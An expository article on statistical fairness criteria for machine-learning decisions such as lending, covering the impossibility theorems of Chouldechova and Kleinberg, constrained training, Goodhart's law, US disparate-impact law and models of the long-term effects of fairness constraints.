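# Statistical fairness criteria as proxy objectives, and what happens when they are optimised

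## Fairness criteria, proxies and Goodhart's law

Statistical fairness criteria are numerical conditions for judging whether a decision rule treats groups of people alike. Each criterion requires a particular rate, such as the share of loan applicants who get a loan, to be equal across the groups. The criteria are usually applied to lending, hiring, college admissions and criminal justice, where institutions increasingly rely on predictions from machine-learning systems trained on past cases. The groups usually differ in race or sex. The protected group is the one, often disadvantaged, whose treatment prompted the concern.

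An auditor can use a fairness criterion to measure a system, calculating each group's rates after the decisions are made and reporting the gap. A designer can also build the criterion into training as a fairness constraint, so that the system searches for the most profitable or most accurate rule among those that satisfy it. Some writers value equal rates in themselves. Others treat them as a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure, such as the absence of discrimination or the welfare of the protected group. If equal rates are a proxy, a fairness constraint raises the concern known as Goodhart's law, which is that a proxy useful for measuring a goal may work badly as a target.

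### Four criteria

Suppose a lender decides on loan applications from two groups, A and B, where A is the protected group. G is the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if not. A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay, P(Y = 1 | G). Its selection rate is the share the lender approves, P(D = 1 | G).

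Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is equality of selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes statistical parity as a stronger version of a guideline in American employment regulation, under which every group's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A lender can measure statistical parity without repayment data, which is convenient because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) connects this convenience with the criterion's place in many legal and professional frameworks.

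*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity, both of which go back to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender could choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the criterion, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice, because a lender with little data on one group will choose badly there anyway. Second, when base rates of repayment differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a lender who approves exactly the people who would repay.

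Hardt and his co-authors proposed two criteria that do take repayment into account. Equalized odds is the condition

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

When y = 1, the two sides are true positive rates, the shares of applicants who get a loan among those who would repay. When y = 0, they are false positive rates, the shares who get a loan among those who would default. Equal opportunity requires equality only for y = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The perfect lender satisfies both criteria.

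Calibration concerns a score instead of a yes-or-no decision. Let R be the score, for instance an estimated probability of repayment. The score is calibrated when any given value of it goes with the same repayment rate in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every r

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this form. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter one, in which the common rate must also equal r, so that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay. Predictive parity is closely related but covers only people above the cut-off, and requires the share of these approved applicants who repay, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), to be equal across groups. Equalized odds compares decisions among people with the same outcome, while calibration and predictive parity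 compare outcomes among people with the same score or decision.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 40 would repay, and the lender approves 30 of them along with 10 who would default. In group B, 60 would repay, and the lender approves 45 of them along with 10 who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 55 of 100 = 55% |
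| True positive rate | 30 of 40 = 75% | 45 of 60 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 60 = 16.7% | 10 of 40 = 25% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 30 of 40 = 75% | 45 of 55 = 81.8% |

Equal opportunity holds, but demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all fail. Calibration also fails if we treat the decision as a two-valued score, because 10 of the 60 rejected applicants in group A would have repaid (16.7%), compared with 15 of 45 in group B (33.3%).

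The failures suggest biases in opposite directions. Group A is worse off by selection rate, but its approved applicants default more often, which suggests that the lender was more lenient with group A. Someone already convinced of a bias in either direction could find a row in the table to support that view.

### Why the criteria conflict

COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe to estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, was the subject of a public dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. (A "positive" prediction here is unfavourable, so false positives harm defendants, whereas in lending false negatives harm applicants.) Northpointe replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed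 ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were numerically correct.

She then showed why both had to be right. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of positive predictions that turn out correct (in lending, the share of approved applicants who repay). In a group of n people there are TPR × p × n true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × n false positives, and the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

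FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender's figures satisfy it: for group A, 0.667 × 0.333 × 0.75 = 16.7%, and for group B, 1.5 × 0.222 × 0.75 = 25%. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p). If the lender kept both true positive rates at 75% and also wanted 75% of approved applicants in each group to repay, it would have to approve 15 of the 40 would-be defaulters in group B, a false positive rate of 37.5% compared with 16.7% in group A. In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable at any cut-off where COMPAS had predictive parity.

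The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. It has three conditions: calibration within each group, an equal average score across groups among people who truly have the outcome, and an equal average score across groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. That average is also p × a + (1 − p) × b, where a is the average score of people with the outcome and b the average score of people without it. The other two conditions make a and b the same in both groups, so if the base rates differ, p = p × a + (1 − p) × b must hold for two values of p. This is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Allowing small violations helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a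 score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data are close to having equal base rates or allowing perfect prediction.

Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and FPR in both groups, so the lender's selection rates are 0.4 TPR + 0.6 FPR in group A and 0.6 TPR + 0.4 FPR in group B. These are equal only when TPR = FPR, which means the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, state the general result that the two criteria cannot both hold if base rates differ and the predictions carry any information about the outcome.

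These results have narrow exceptions. In Chouldechova's equation, a lender who never approves a defaulter has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and can then match the true positive rates and keep predictive parity. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* rules out such exceptions for equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ and every combination of group, outcome and prediction has a nonzero probability. Benger and Ligett also measure how far a predictor departs from each criterion, and find that when the data reveal group membership, the best attainable combinations lie along a continuous curve. A designer can therefore give up some calibration for more balanced error rates without abandoning either entirely, but must still choose how much of each to give up.

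The mathematics does not determine which fairness criterion to use, so someone has to choose. No decision rule can change the applicants' base rates at the time of the decision, and the theorem of Kleinberg and his co-authors applies to a human loan officer as much as to an algorithm. Kleinberg and his co-authors do not recommend any one criterion. Chouldechova remarks that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Whoever picks equal opportunity over demographic parity takes a position on what applicants are owed, even if they don't describe it that way.

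### How a criterion enters training

Once chosen, the criterion has to act on the decision rule. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, write the unconstrained problem of a bank as maximising

U(τ) = Σ_j g_j Σ_x π_j(x) τ_j(x) u(x)

where g_j is group j's share of the population, π_j(x) the share of that group with credit score x, τ_j(x) the probability that the bank approves an applicant from group j with score x, and u(x) the profit that the bank expects from such a loan. The strict way to add a criterion is to maximise U(τ) only over policies in a permitted set C. For demographic parity, C contains the policies whose selection rates are equal in the two groups. For equal opportunity it contains those with equal true positive rates.

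The softer way is to let the bank violate the criterion and charge it for doing so:

maximise U(τ) − λ Φ(β_A − β_B)

Here β_A and β_B are the selection rates, Φ is a convex penalty function such as the absolute value, and λ sets how heavily a gap between the rates is penalised. At λ = 0 the bank maximises only profit. As λ tends to infinity, the solution approaches that of the strict constraint.

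If each repaid loan earns one unit and each default loses one, the original rule of the lender in the worked example earns (30 − 10) + (45 − 10) = 55. Suppose an alternative rule approves 50 people in each group, of whom 33 repay in group A and 42 in group B. It has equal selection rates and earns (33 − 17) + (42 − 8) = 50. If the penalty is λ times the absolute difference in selection rates, the original rule scores 55 − 0.15λ and the alternative scores 50, so the lender switches once λ passes about 33. The new rule satisfies demographic parity but no longer satisfies equal opportunity, because the true positive rates are now 82.5% in group A and 70% in group B. It also approves seven more people in group A who default.

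Agarwal and colleagues adapt the same idea to work with nearly any learning algorithm. They minimise the error rate subject to a list of linear inequalities, two for each equality in the criterion. Each inequality has a multiplier, like λ, that sets the penalty for violating it. Training then resembles a game between two players. One repeatedly picks the classifier with the lowest total of error and penalties, and the other raises the multiplier on whichever inequality that classifier violates, until neither can do much better by changing its choice. The designer can allow some slack in each inequality. The method does not handle calibration or predictive parity, because they compare outcomes among the people the classifier selects, and that group changes with the classifier. If the designer enters criteria that contradict one another, the method no longer guarantees anything.

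Hardt and colleagues instead leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its outputs afterwards, using decision thresholds that can differ by group. The problem has the same structure, since they choose the adjustment that minimises expected loss subject to equalized odds or equal opportunity.

In every version, the criterion is part of the specification, which is everything that determines what the optimisation counts as a good rule. Two banks with identical data and profit functions will arrive at different rules if one defines C by demographic parity and the other by equal opportunity, or if they set λ differently. The problem includes the requirement of equal rates but not the designer's reasons for wanting them. A rule that meets the requirement in a way the designer would reject, such as by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, is therefore acceptable under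 the specification, and the optimisation will choose it if it is the most profitable rule in C.

A fairness constraint is a milder target than an ordinary objective, such as a sales figure that staff must push ever higher. Once the gap has closed, there is nothing more to gain in fairness, and the remaining pressure comes from profit or accuracy. That pressure can still do harm, because the optimiser closes the gap in whichever way is most profitable. Weerts and colleagues distinguish a fairness metric, which someone measures, from a fairness constraint, which an algorithm must meet, and observe that anyone who turns a metric into a constraint is assuming an exception to Goodhart's law.

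### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The social scientist Donald Campbell, who arguably has the better claim to priority, formulated a similar law. He held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. The most familiar wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is also the least specific and, unlike Campbell's, doesn't explain why the measure fails.

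Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four ways this can happen.

The simplest variant is regressional, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for noise. A school that awards a prize to the top scorer in a single exam will usually pick a good student who also had a good day. If ability and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a student who scores 20 points above the mean is on average only 10 points above it in ability. The top scorer still has the highest expected ability, but it is lower than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

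An extremal effect occurs when selection on a proxy reaches values at which its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, so a coach who prefers tall recruits will do well for a while. But the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The relationship fails either because it was too simple to describe extreme cases or because different causes dominate in those cases.

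In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone intervenes on the system, and the intervention itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, exam marks normally reflect learning. If a teacher raises every grade without teaching the students anything more, the new marks are a worse measure of learning than the old ones.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. In a story that may be legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the money. Dead cobras had been a reasonable sign of fewer live ones until the reward gave people a reason to breed more.

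Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, even when everyone acts in good faith. Causal effects depend on how the decision-maker changes the system, and adversarial effects depend on how other people respond. These variants often occur together. A lender can close a gap in selection rates in several ways, and which variants apply depends on the method it uses.

### Misspecification and Goodhart effects

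Some proxies fail because of misspecification rather than a Goodhart effect. Misspecification is a mismatch between the stated objective or constraint and the designer's intent that exists before any optimisation takes place. Suppose a regulator wants loans to leave borrowers in group A better off, and requires equal selection rates. Some policies with equal selection rates help group A and some do not, so the requirement already differs from the aim. One could establish this analytically, without training a model.

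A Goodhart effect requires a proxy that tracked its goal before anyone optimised it. Suppose that, with no fairness rule in place, the banks with small gaps in selection rates between two groups happen to be those that assess applicants from both groups with equal care. The gap is then a decent indicator of care. If a regulator starts fining banks for the gap, some may close it by approving applicants from group A more or less at random. A small gap then becomes weak evidence of care, because banks have changed how they satisfy the criterion even though its formula is the same.

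One way to distinguish misspecification from a Goodhart effect is to hold the proxy fixed and vary how strongly rules are optimised for it. If the mismatch between proxy and goal is just as large among rules that nobody tuned to the proxy, it is misspecification. If the proxy tracks the goal well among untuned rules but increasingly poorly as tuning intensifies, there is a Goodhart effect.

The boundary between flaws already in a proxy and damage caused by optimising it is not always clear. In the regressional case, the noise was in the proxy from the start, and selection only exposed it. In the extremal case, the proxy may have been a poor formula all along, but its errors were small over the ordinary range. Most Goodhart effects depend on some existing imperfection, and a proxy that matched its goal exactly under every policy would not get worse when optimised. It is useful to ask how much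 of the damage was there already and how much the optimisation added.

The remedy for a failed fairness criterion depends on whether the criterion was misspecified or the failure is a Goodhart effect. A better criterion fixes a misspecification, but a Goodhart effect may recur once someone optimises for the replacement. It is therefore worth asking which problem explains Liu and colleagues' finding that a fairness constraint can lower the average credit score of the group it was supposed to protect.

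## The case for enforcing the criteria as they stand

Liu and colleagues' finding counts directly against a fairness constraint meant to raise credit scores, but many supporters of such constraints have other purposes. Some think equal rates are part of what a lender owes its applicants. Others want a check on the lender that works even when nobody can predict how a loan will affect the borrower. On either view, a regulator can enforce a criterion without first forecasting its effect on the protected group.

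### Definition, warning sign and constraint

A fairness criterion can serve as a definition of fairness, as a warning sign or as a constraint. Someone who uses equal opportunity as a definition holds that a lender with unequal true positive rates treats applicants unfairly, whatever the reason for the gap. Someone who uses it as a warning sign thinks the lender should explain the gap, and will accept the gap if the explanation is good. Someone who uses it as a constraint requires the lender to close the gap.

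A rule can be worth enforcing even if it doesn't define the wrong it is meant to prevent. Driving at 31 miles an hour is not wrong in itself, but where the limit is 30, police can fine a driver for it without predicting a crash. The limit is useful because officers can measure speed, and because drivers left to judge the risk themselves would often judge it in their own favour. Similarly, a bank holds the data on its lending and profits from its decisions. If the law told it to lend in whatever way was best for group A, the bank would supply most of the evidence about what was best. Requiring equal rates across groups leaves the bank less room for self-serving argument.

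Anyone who defends the criteria by comparing them to speed limits still relies on a general forecast. Legislators set speed limits because they expect faster driving to usually do more damage, even if the police don't predict whether a particular driver will cause any. Only a person who uses the criterion as a definition of fairness can do without forecasts entirely.

### Who pays for poor prediction

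A lender that cannot tell which members of group A would repay will refuse many of them. The refused applicants bear much of the burden of the lender's poor predictions, though they can do nothing to improve its model. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity shifts this burden to the lender, which is able to improve the model.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay. Each repaid loan earns one unit and each default loses one. The lender can identify every repayer in group B. In group A it can only sort people into a high band of 30, of whom 24 would repay, and a low band of 70, of whom 26 would. Without a constraint, it lends to the repayers in group B and only the high band in group A. It earns 50 from group B and 24 − 6 = 18 from group A, or 68 in total. The 26 people in group A's low band who would have repaid get no loan. Under equal opportunity,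 the lender's most profitable policy is to approve everyone in group A, so that every repayer in both groups gets a loan. It then earns nothing from group A and 50 in total.

Data that identified every repayer in group A would raise the lender's profit to 100 with or without the constraint. The gain would be 32 units for the unconstrained lender and 50 for the constrained one, so a project to obtain the data at a cost of 40 would be profitable only under the constraint.

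Equalized odds gives the lender a stronger incentive than equal opportunity does. The lender must have the same true and false positive rates in both groups, and it can only choose rates that it can achieve in the group it predicts worst. Its accuracy for everyone falls to that level, however small the group is, whereas under equal opportunity a small group costs the lender little.

Hardt and colleagues estimated these costs from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. Their hypothetical lender profits from borrowers whose chance of defaulting on any account is below 18%. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Better predictions could recover part of the 7.2% that the lender loses under equal opportunity.

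These figures measure the incentive, but Hardt and colleagues did not study whether lenders respond to it. A lender might lend less instead. Hardt and colleagues calculated that equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group. The argument also depends on the assumption that only the lender loses from a default. In the example above, 50 people in group A get loans they will not repay under the constraint, up from 6 without it. If default hurts them too, they bear some of the harm from the lender's poor predictions.

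### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law has long used gaps in selection rates as a warning sign. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), traces the practice to Griggs v. Duke Power Co., a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance, and both excluded black applicants disproportionately. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress set out a procedure for it in 1991. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can answer that the practice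 is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that the plaintiff has identified and that has a smaller disparity.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 40% of applicants from group A and 55% from group B, the ratio is 40/55, or 73%, which is below four-fifths. The employer would need to hire 44% of group A to meet the threshold.

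The ratio is a rough guide, and the Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. An employer that hires three of ten applicants from group A and four of ten from group B has a ratio of 75%, but a single hire accounts for the gap. An employer that hires 45% of 10,000 applicants from group A and 50% of 10,000 from group B has a ratio of 90%, but chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Agencies may treat the second gap as adverse impact if it also matters in practice. An employer with a low ratio can defend its procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that test scores predict job performance. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC discussed how the same requirements may apply to selection tools that use artificial intelligence.

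The Office of Legal Counsel objects that fear of liability makes employers treat the warning sign as a constraint. Its main example is Ricci v. DeStefano, in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. One case does not show how many employers act this way, but if many do, a small gap becomes weaker evidence that an employer's tests are fair, which is a Goodhart effect.

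The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), telling all agencies to deprioritise it. The EEOC then directed staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations by the end of September 2025 and let complainants sue privately, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

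On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures were unconstitutional. The Office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. In the Justice Department's summary, an employer must show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its Guidelines, probably including the four-fifths rule. *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency has scheduled the withdrawal to take effect in January 2027.

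Title VII is still in force, and private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring disparate-impact claims, as National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out. The disagreement is partly about what a gap indicates. In Griggs, the Court objected to arbitrary barriers whether or not anyone intended them, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel accepts a gap only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination.

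### A temporary constraint in a model labour market

Demographic parity might also change the conditions that made the groups unequal. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models two groups with the same distribution of ability. One of them, here called group A, starts with a worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of all its members who have recently performed well in skilled jobs. Hu and Chen assume that education costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation, because the group has fewer resources.

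Each worker first decides how much to invest in education, and investing more makes her more likely to be qualified. Firms in a temporary labour market observe her investment and her group, but not whether she is qualified. If they turn her away, she can never compete for skilled jobs again. If they hire her, she chooses how hard to work and builds a record of good and bad results. Working hard is more of a burden for her if she is unqualified. She later moves to a permanent labour market, where firms hire anyone with a good enough record, regardless of group.

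Suppose firms in the temporary market ignore group membership and set one investment threshold for everyone. Because education costs group A more, its members need greater ability to reach the threshold. Fewer of them are hired, so fewer perform well in skilled jobs. Group A's reputation stays low, and its next generation faces the same high costs. The inequality can therefore last indefinitely, even though firms treat equal investments equally.

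Hu and Chen impose demographic parity on the temporary market only. A firm that wants to hire 30% of all workers must hire 30% of each group, so it sets a lower investment threshold for group A. The most able 30% of each group are hired. Since the workers hired from each group are equally able, any gap in their performance comes from a gap in qualifications. Hu and Chen show that the performance gap is smaller than the qualifications gap that produced it. Performance then determines reputation, which affects the education costs and qualifications of the next generation. If the gap shrinks by a fifth each round, a gap of 10 percentage points falls to 8, then 6.4, and is about 1 after ten rounds. The investment thresholds also converge, until firms would hire equal shares without the rule.

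Hu and Chen also prove that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find at the highest wage they will pay, the equal outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than under group-blind hiring. Group A gains jobs. Some members of group B lose a place in the temporary market, but they would have failed to get permanent jobs anyway. This comparison does not include the value of the temporary jobs they lose.

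The convergence depends on strong assumptions. If ability differed between the groups, hiring the same share of each would not produce equally able recruits. If a better reputation did not lower the cost of education, one generation's success would not help the next. Hu and Chen also assume, with little argument, that the feedback from reputation to qualifications never widens a gap. They did not test the model on data. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury had shown, with different assumptions about incentives, that affirmative action can make two groups equally skilled under some conditions but leave them unequal under others. Hu and Chen also concede that outcomes may not be fair by any standard before the groups reach equality.

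Liu and colleagues model one step ahead and call their approach complementary to Hu and Chen's. A constraint could fail a one-step test and still be worth keeping if the early losses were temporary and the later gains lasted. But defending demographic parity this way requires a forecast that is harder to make than a bank's prediction of next year's credit scores.

### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

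Anyone who wants to avoid forecasts altogether has to show that equal rates matter in themselves. Philosophers have debated this mainly for error rates. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), observes that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat her. A court that acts on a risk score has to balance the risk of detaining someone who would not have reoffended against the risk of releasing someone who would. If the ratio of wrongful detentions to mistaken releases is higher for black defendants than for white ones, the court may be giving less weight to the wrongful detention of black people. Hellman regards an unequal ratio as an important reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself.

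Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. A group's false positive rate depends on both how risk is spread among its members and how the decision-maker treats them. Suppose a lender approves 10 of the 40 people in a group who would default, a false positive rate of 25%. Then 40 more people with no prospect of repaying apply, and the lender refuses them all. The rate falls to 12.5%, although the lender treats the earlier applicants the same as before.

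Brian Hedden offers the best-known counterexample in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. The table gives one version, in which the coins land heads exactly in proportion to their chances.

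| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 = 90% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Share of predicted heads that land heads | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Of the criteria considered so far, it satisfies only calibration. Yet it uses the best possible information about each person's coin and ignores the room, so Hedden concludes that it is fair to everyone. If he is right, none of the violated criteria is necessary for fairness, though a violation can still be evidence that something is wrong.

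Eleonora Viganò and colleagues reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that a label describes the person's own coin, while most algorithms judge a person from data about other people who resemble her. A criterion that fairness does not require for the coin algorithm may therefore be necessary for algorithms that rely on data about others. Benjamin Eva, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), proposes a different statistical requirement, that the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. The coin algorithm meets it, since the average label in each room is 50%. One could also object that rooms have no history, whereas past discrimination may explain why members of group A hold worse coins. Hedden can answer that the injustice lies in how people got their coins, and that an algorithm that reads the labels correctly did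 not cause it.

A mathematical result from Hardt and colleagues supports the same conclusion as Hedden's example. They construct two situations. In one, the most accurate score uses race, or a stand-in for it such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ by race. The statistics linking race, repayment and score are identical in both, so no criterion that uses only those statistics can distinguish profiling from reliance on wealth. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason for further scrutiny but not as proof of unfairness, and they do not treat compliance as proof of fairness.

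The coin example is a strong objection to using equal error rates as a definition of fairness, at least a universal one, but a much weaker objection to using them as a warning sign or a constraint. A regulator examining a bank has nothing like the coins' labels to show each applicant's true chance of repaying, and often cannot tell whether the bank estimated those chances correctly or was careless with one group.

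### If the criterion hurts the protected group

Suppose that enforcing a criterion makes group A worse off. Someone who defended the criterion as a benefit to group A must give up that defence, at least in this case. Someone who thinks equal rates are fair in themselves can still call unequal rates unfair, but has to explain why group A should be made worse off for the sake of equality, especially if its members would rather not be. For someone who defends the criterion as a safeguard, it matters how often enforcing it does harm. One harmful case doesn't refute the criterion, just as one driver who speeds safely doesn't refute speed limits. But if enforcing the criterion usually hurts group A, the general expectation that justified it is false.

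An investigator who uses the gap as a warning sign has little to concede, because she can keep measuring it even when she decides that closing it would be a mistake in a particular case.

The harm also does not show that the unconstrained rule was fair. A lender that refuses most of the people in group A who would repay, because it never learned to recognise them, has still treated them badly, even if the available way of closing the gap is worse. The damage may come from how the lender met the constraint, since it could have found better data instead of approving people who would default. Group A's average credit score can also fall even if the members who repay their new loans are better off. Whether their gain justifies the losses of those who default is a moral question that cannot be settled by measuring the average.

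## The case that the criteria stand in for welfare

Most people who support a fairness constraint expect it to help the protected group. If a law makes banks lend to group A as often as to group B, its sponsors presumably hope that members of group A will end up with better credit, a car or a house. On this view, equal lending rates are a proxy for the group's welfare, and one can test the proxy by checking what happens to the group after the bank complies. Liu and colleagues did this with a small mathematical model and found that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise group A's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

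### A model of lending with consequences

As before, π_j(x) is the share of group j with credit score x. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. Two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. The bank expects to earn

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

from a loan to someone with score x, where u₊ is its profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, is its loss on a default. So far this is the ordinary problem of a profit-seeking bank. Liu and colleagues add a second function for what the loan does to the borrower:

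Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Here c₊ is the number of points her credit score gains if she repays, and c₋, again negative, is the change if she defaults. A person whom the bank refuses keeps the score she had. If the bank approves applicants from group j with score x at the rate τ_j(x), the group's mean score changes by

Δμ_j = Σ_x π_j(x) τ_j(x) Δ(x)

A policy does active harm to group A if Δμ_A is below zero. It does relative harm if Δμ_A is lower than it would be under the bank's unconstrained, profit-maximising policy. A policy can do relative harm without active harm if group A gains, but gains less than it would have under the unconstrained policy.

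If both u and Δ rise with the score, the bank and the group both do best, for any given number of loans, when the loans go to the highest scorers. Liu and colleagues can therefore describe the bank's policy towards group A by its selection rate alone, and they plot Δμ_A against that rate to get the outcome curve. The curve starts at zero, because a bank that makes no loans changes no scores. It rises while the bank is lending to people who will probably repay, peaks, and then falls as the bank reaches people who will probably default.

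The curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. At any selection rate, the slope equals Δ(x) for the next applicant to be accepted. Since the bank accepts applicants from the highest score down, each new borrower's expected gain is no larger than the last one's. The curve peaks where Δ(x) changes from positive to negative. If the curve later crosses zero, every selection rate beyond that point causes active harm.

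### What the constraints can do

Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone with a positive u(x). Liu and colleagues assume that whenever u(x) is positive, Δ(x) is positive too (their Assumption 1). A bank loses the sum it lent on a bad loan and earns only the interest on a good one, so it should be warier of default than the borrower is. Under this assumption, every loan the unconstrained bank makes has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score, so the total cannot be negative and unconstrained lending never does active harm.

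The proof is short because nearly all of the result follows directly from Assumption 1. The assumption excludes lenders whose fees cover a high rate of default, since they could profit from loans that lower their customers' scores. Even a bank that satisfies it will usually stop short of the peak of group A's outcome curve, because some loans would help the borrower on average but lose the bank money, so a fairness constraint could still do some good.

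Demographic parity requires the bank to use one selection rate for both groups. Suppose it would prefer a low rate in group A and a high one in group B. It must then make unprofitable loans in group A, give up profitable ones in group B, or do some of both. When group A is small, the extra loans to it lose little money, so the bank sets the common rate close to the one it prefers for group B. Liu and colleagues prove that if the rate preferred for group B lies beyond the point where group A's outcome curve crosses zero, demographic parity does active harm to group A whenever that group is a small enough share of the population. An analogous result holds for equal opportunity. They also give conditions under which, for some range of group sizes, each criterion leaves group A better off than unconstrained lending does.

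Which criterion is safer depends on the setting. Equal opportunity does better in a simple case where the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but group A's is shifted downwards. This case also assumes that repayment probability rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone above group A's mean would still raise that mean. Under these conditions, equal opportunity brings improvement wherever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it brings improvement while demographic parity does active harm. Liu and colleagues report that the ranking is reversed in other settings.

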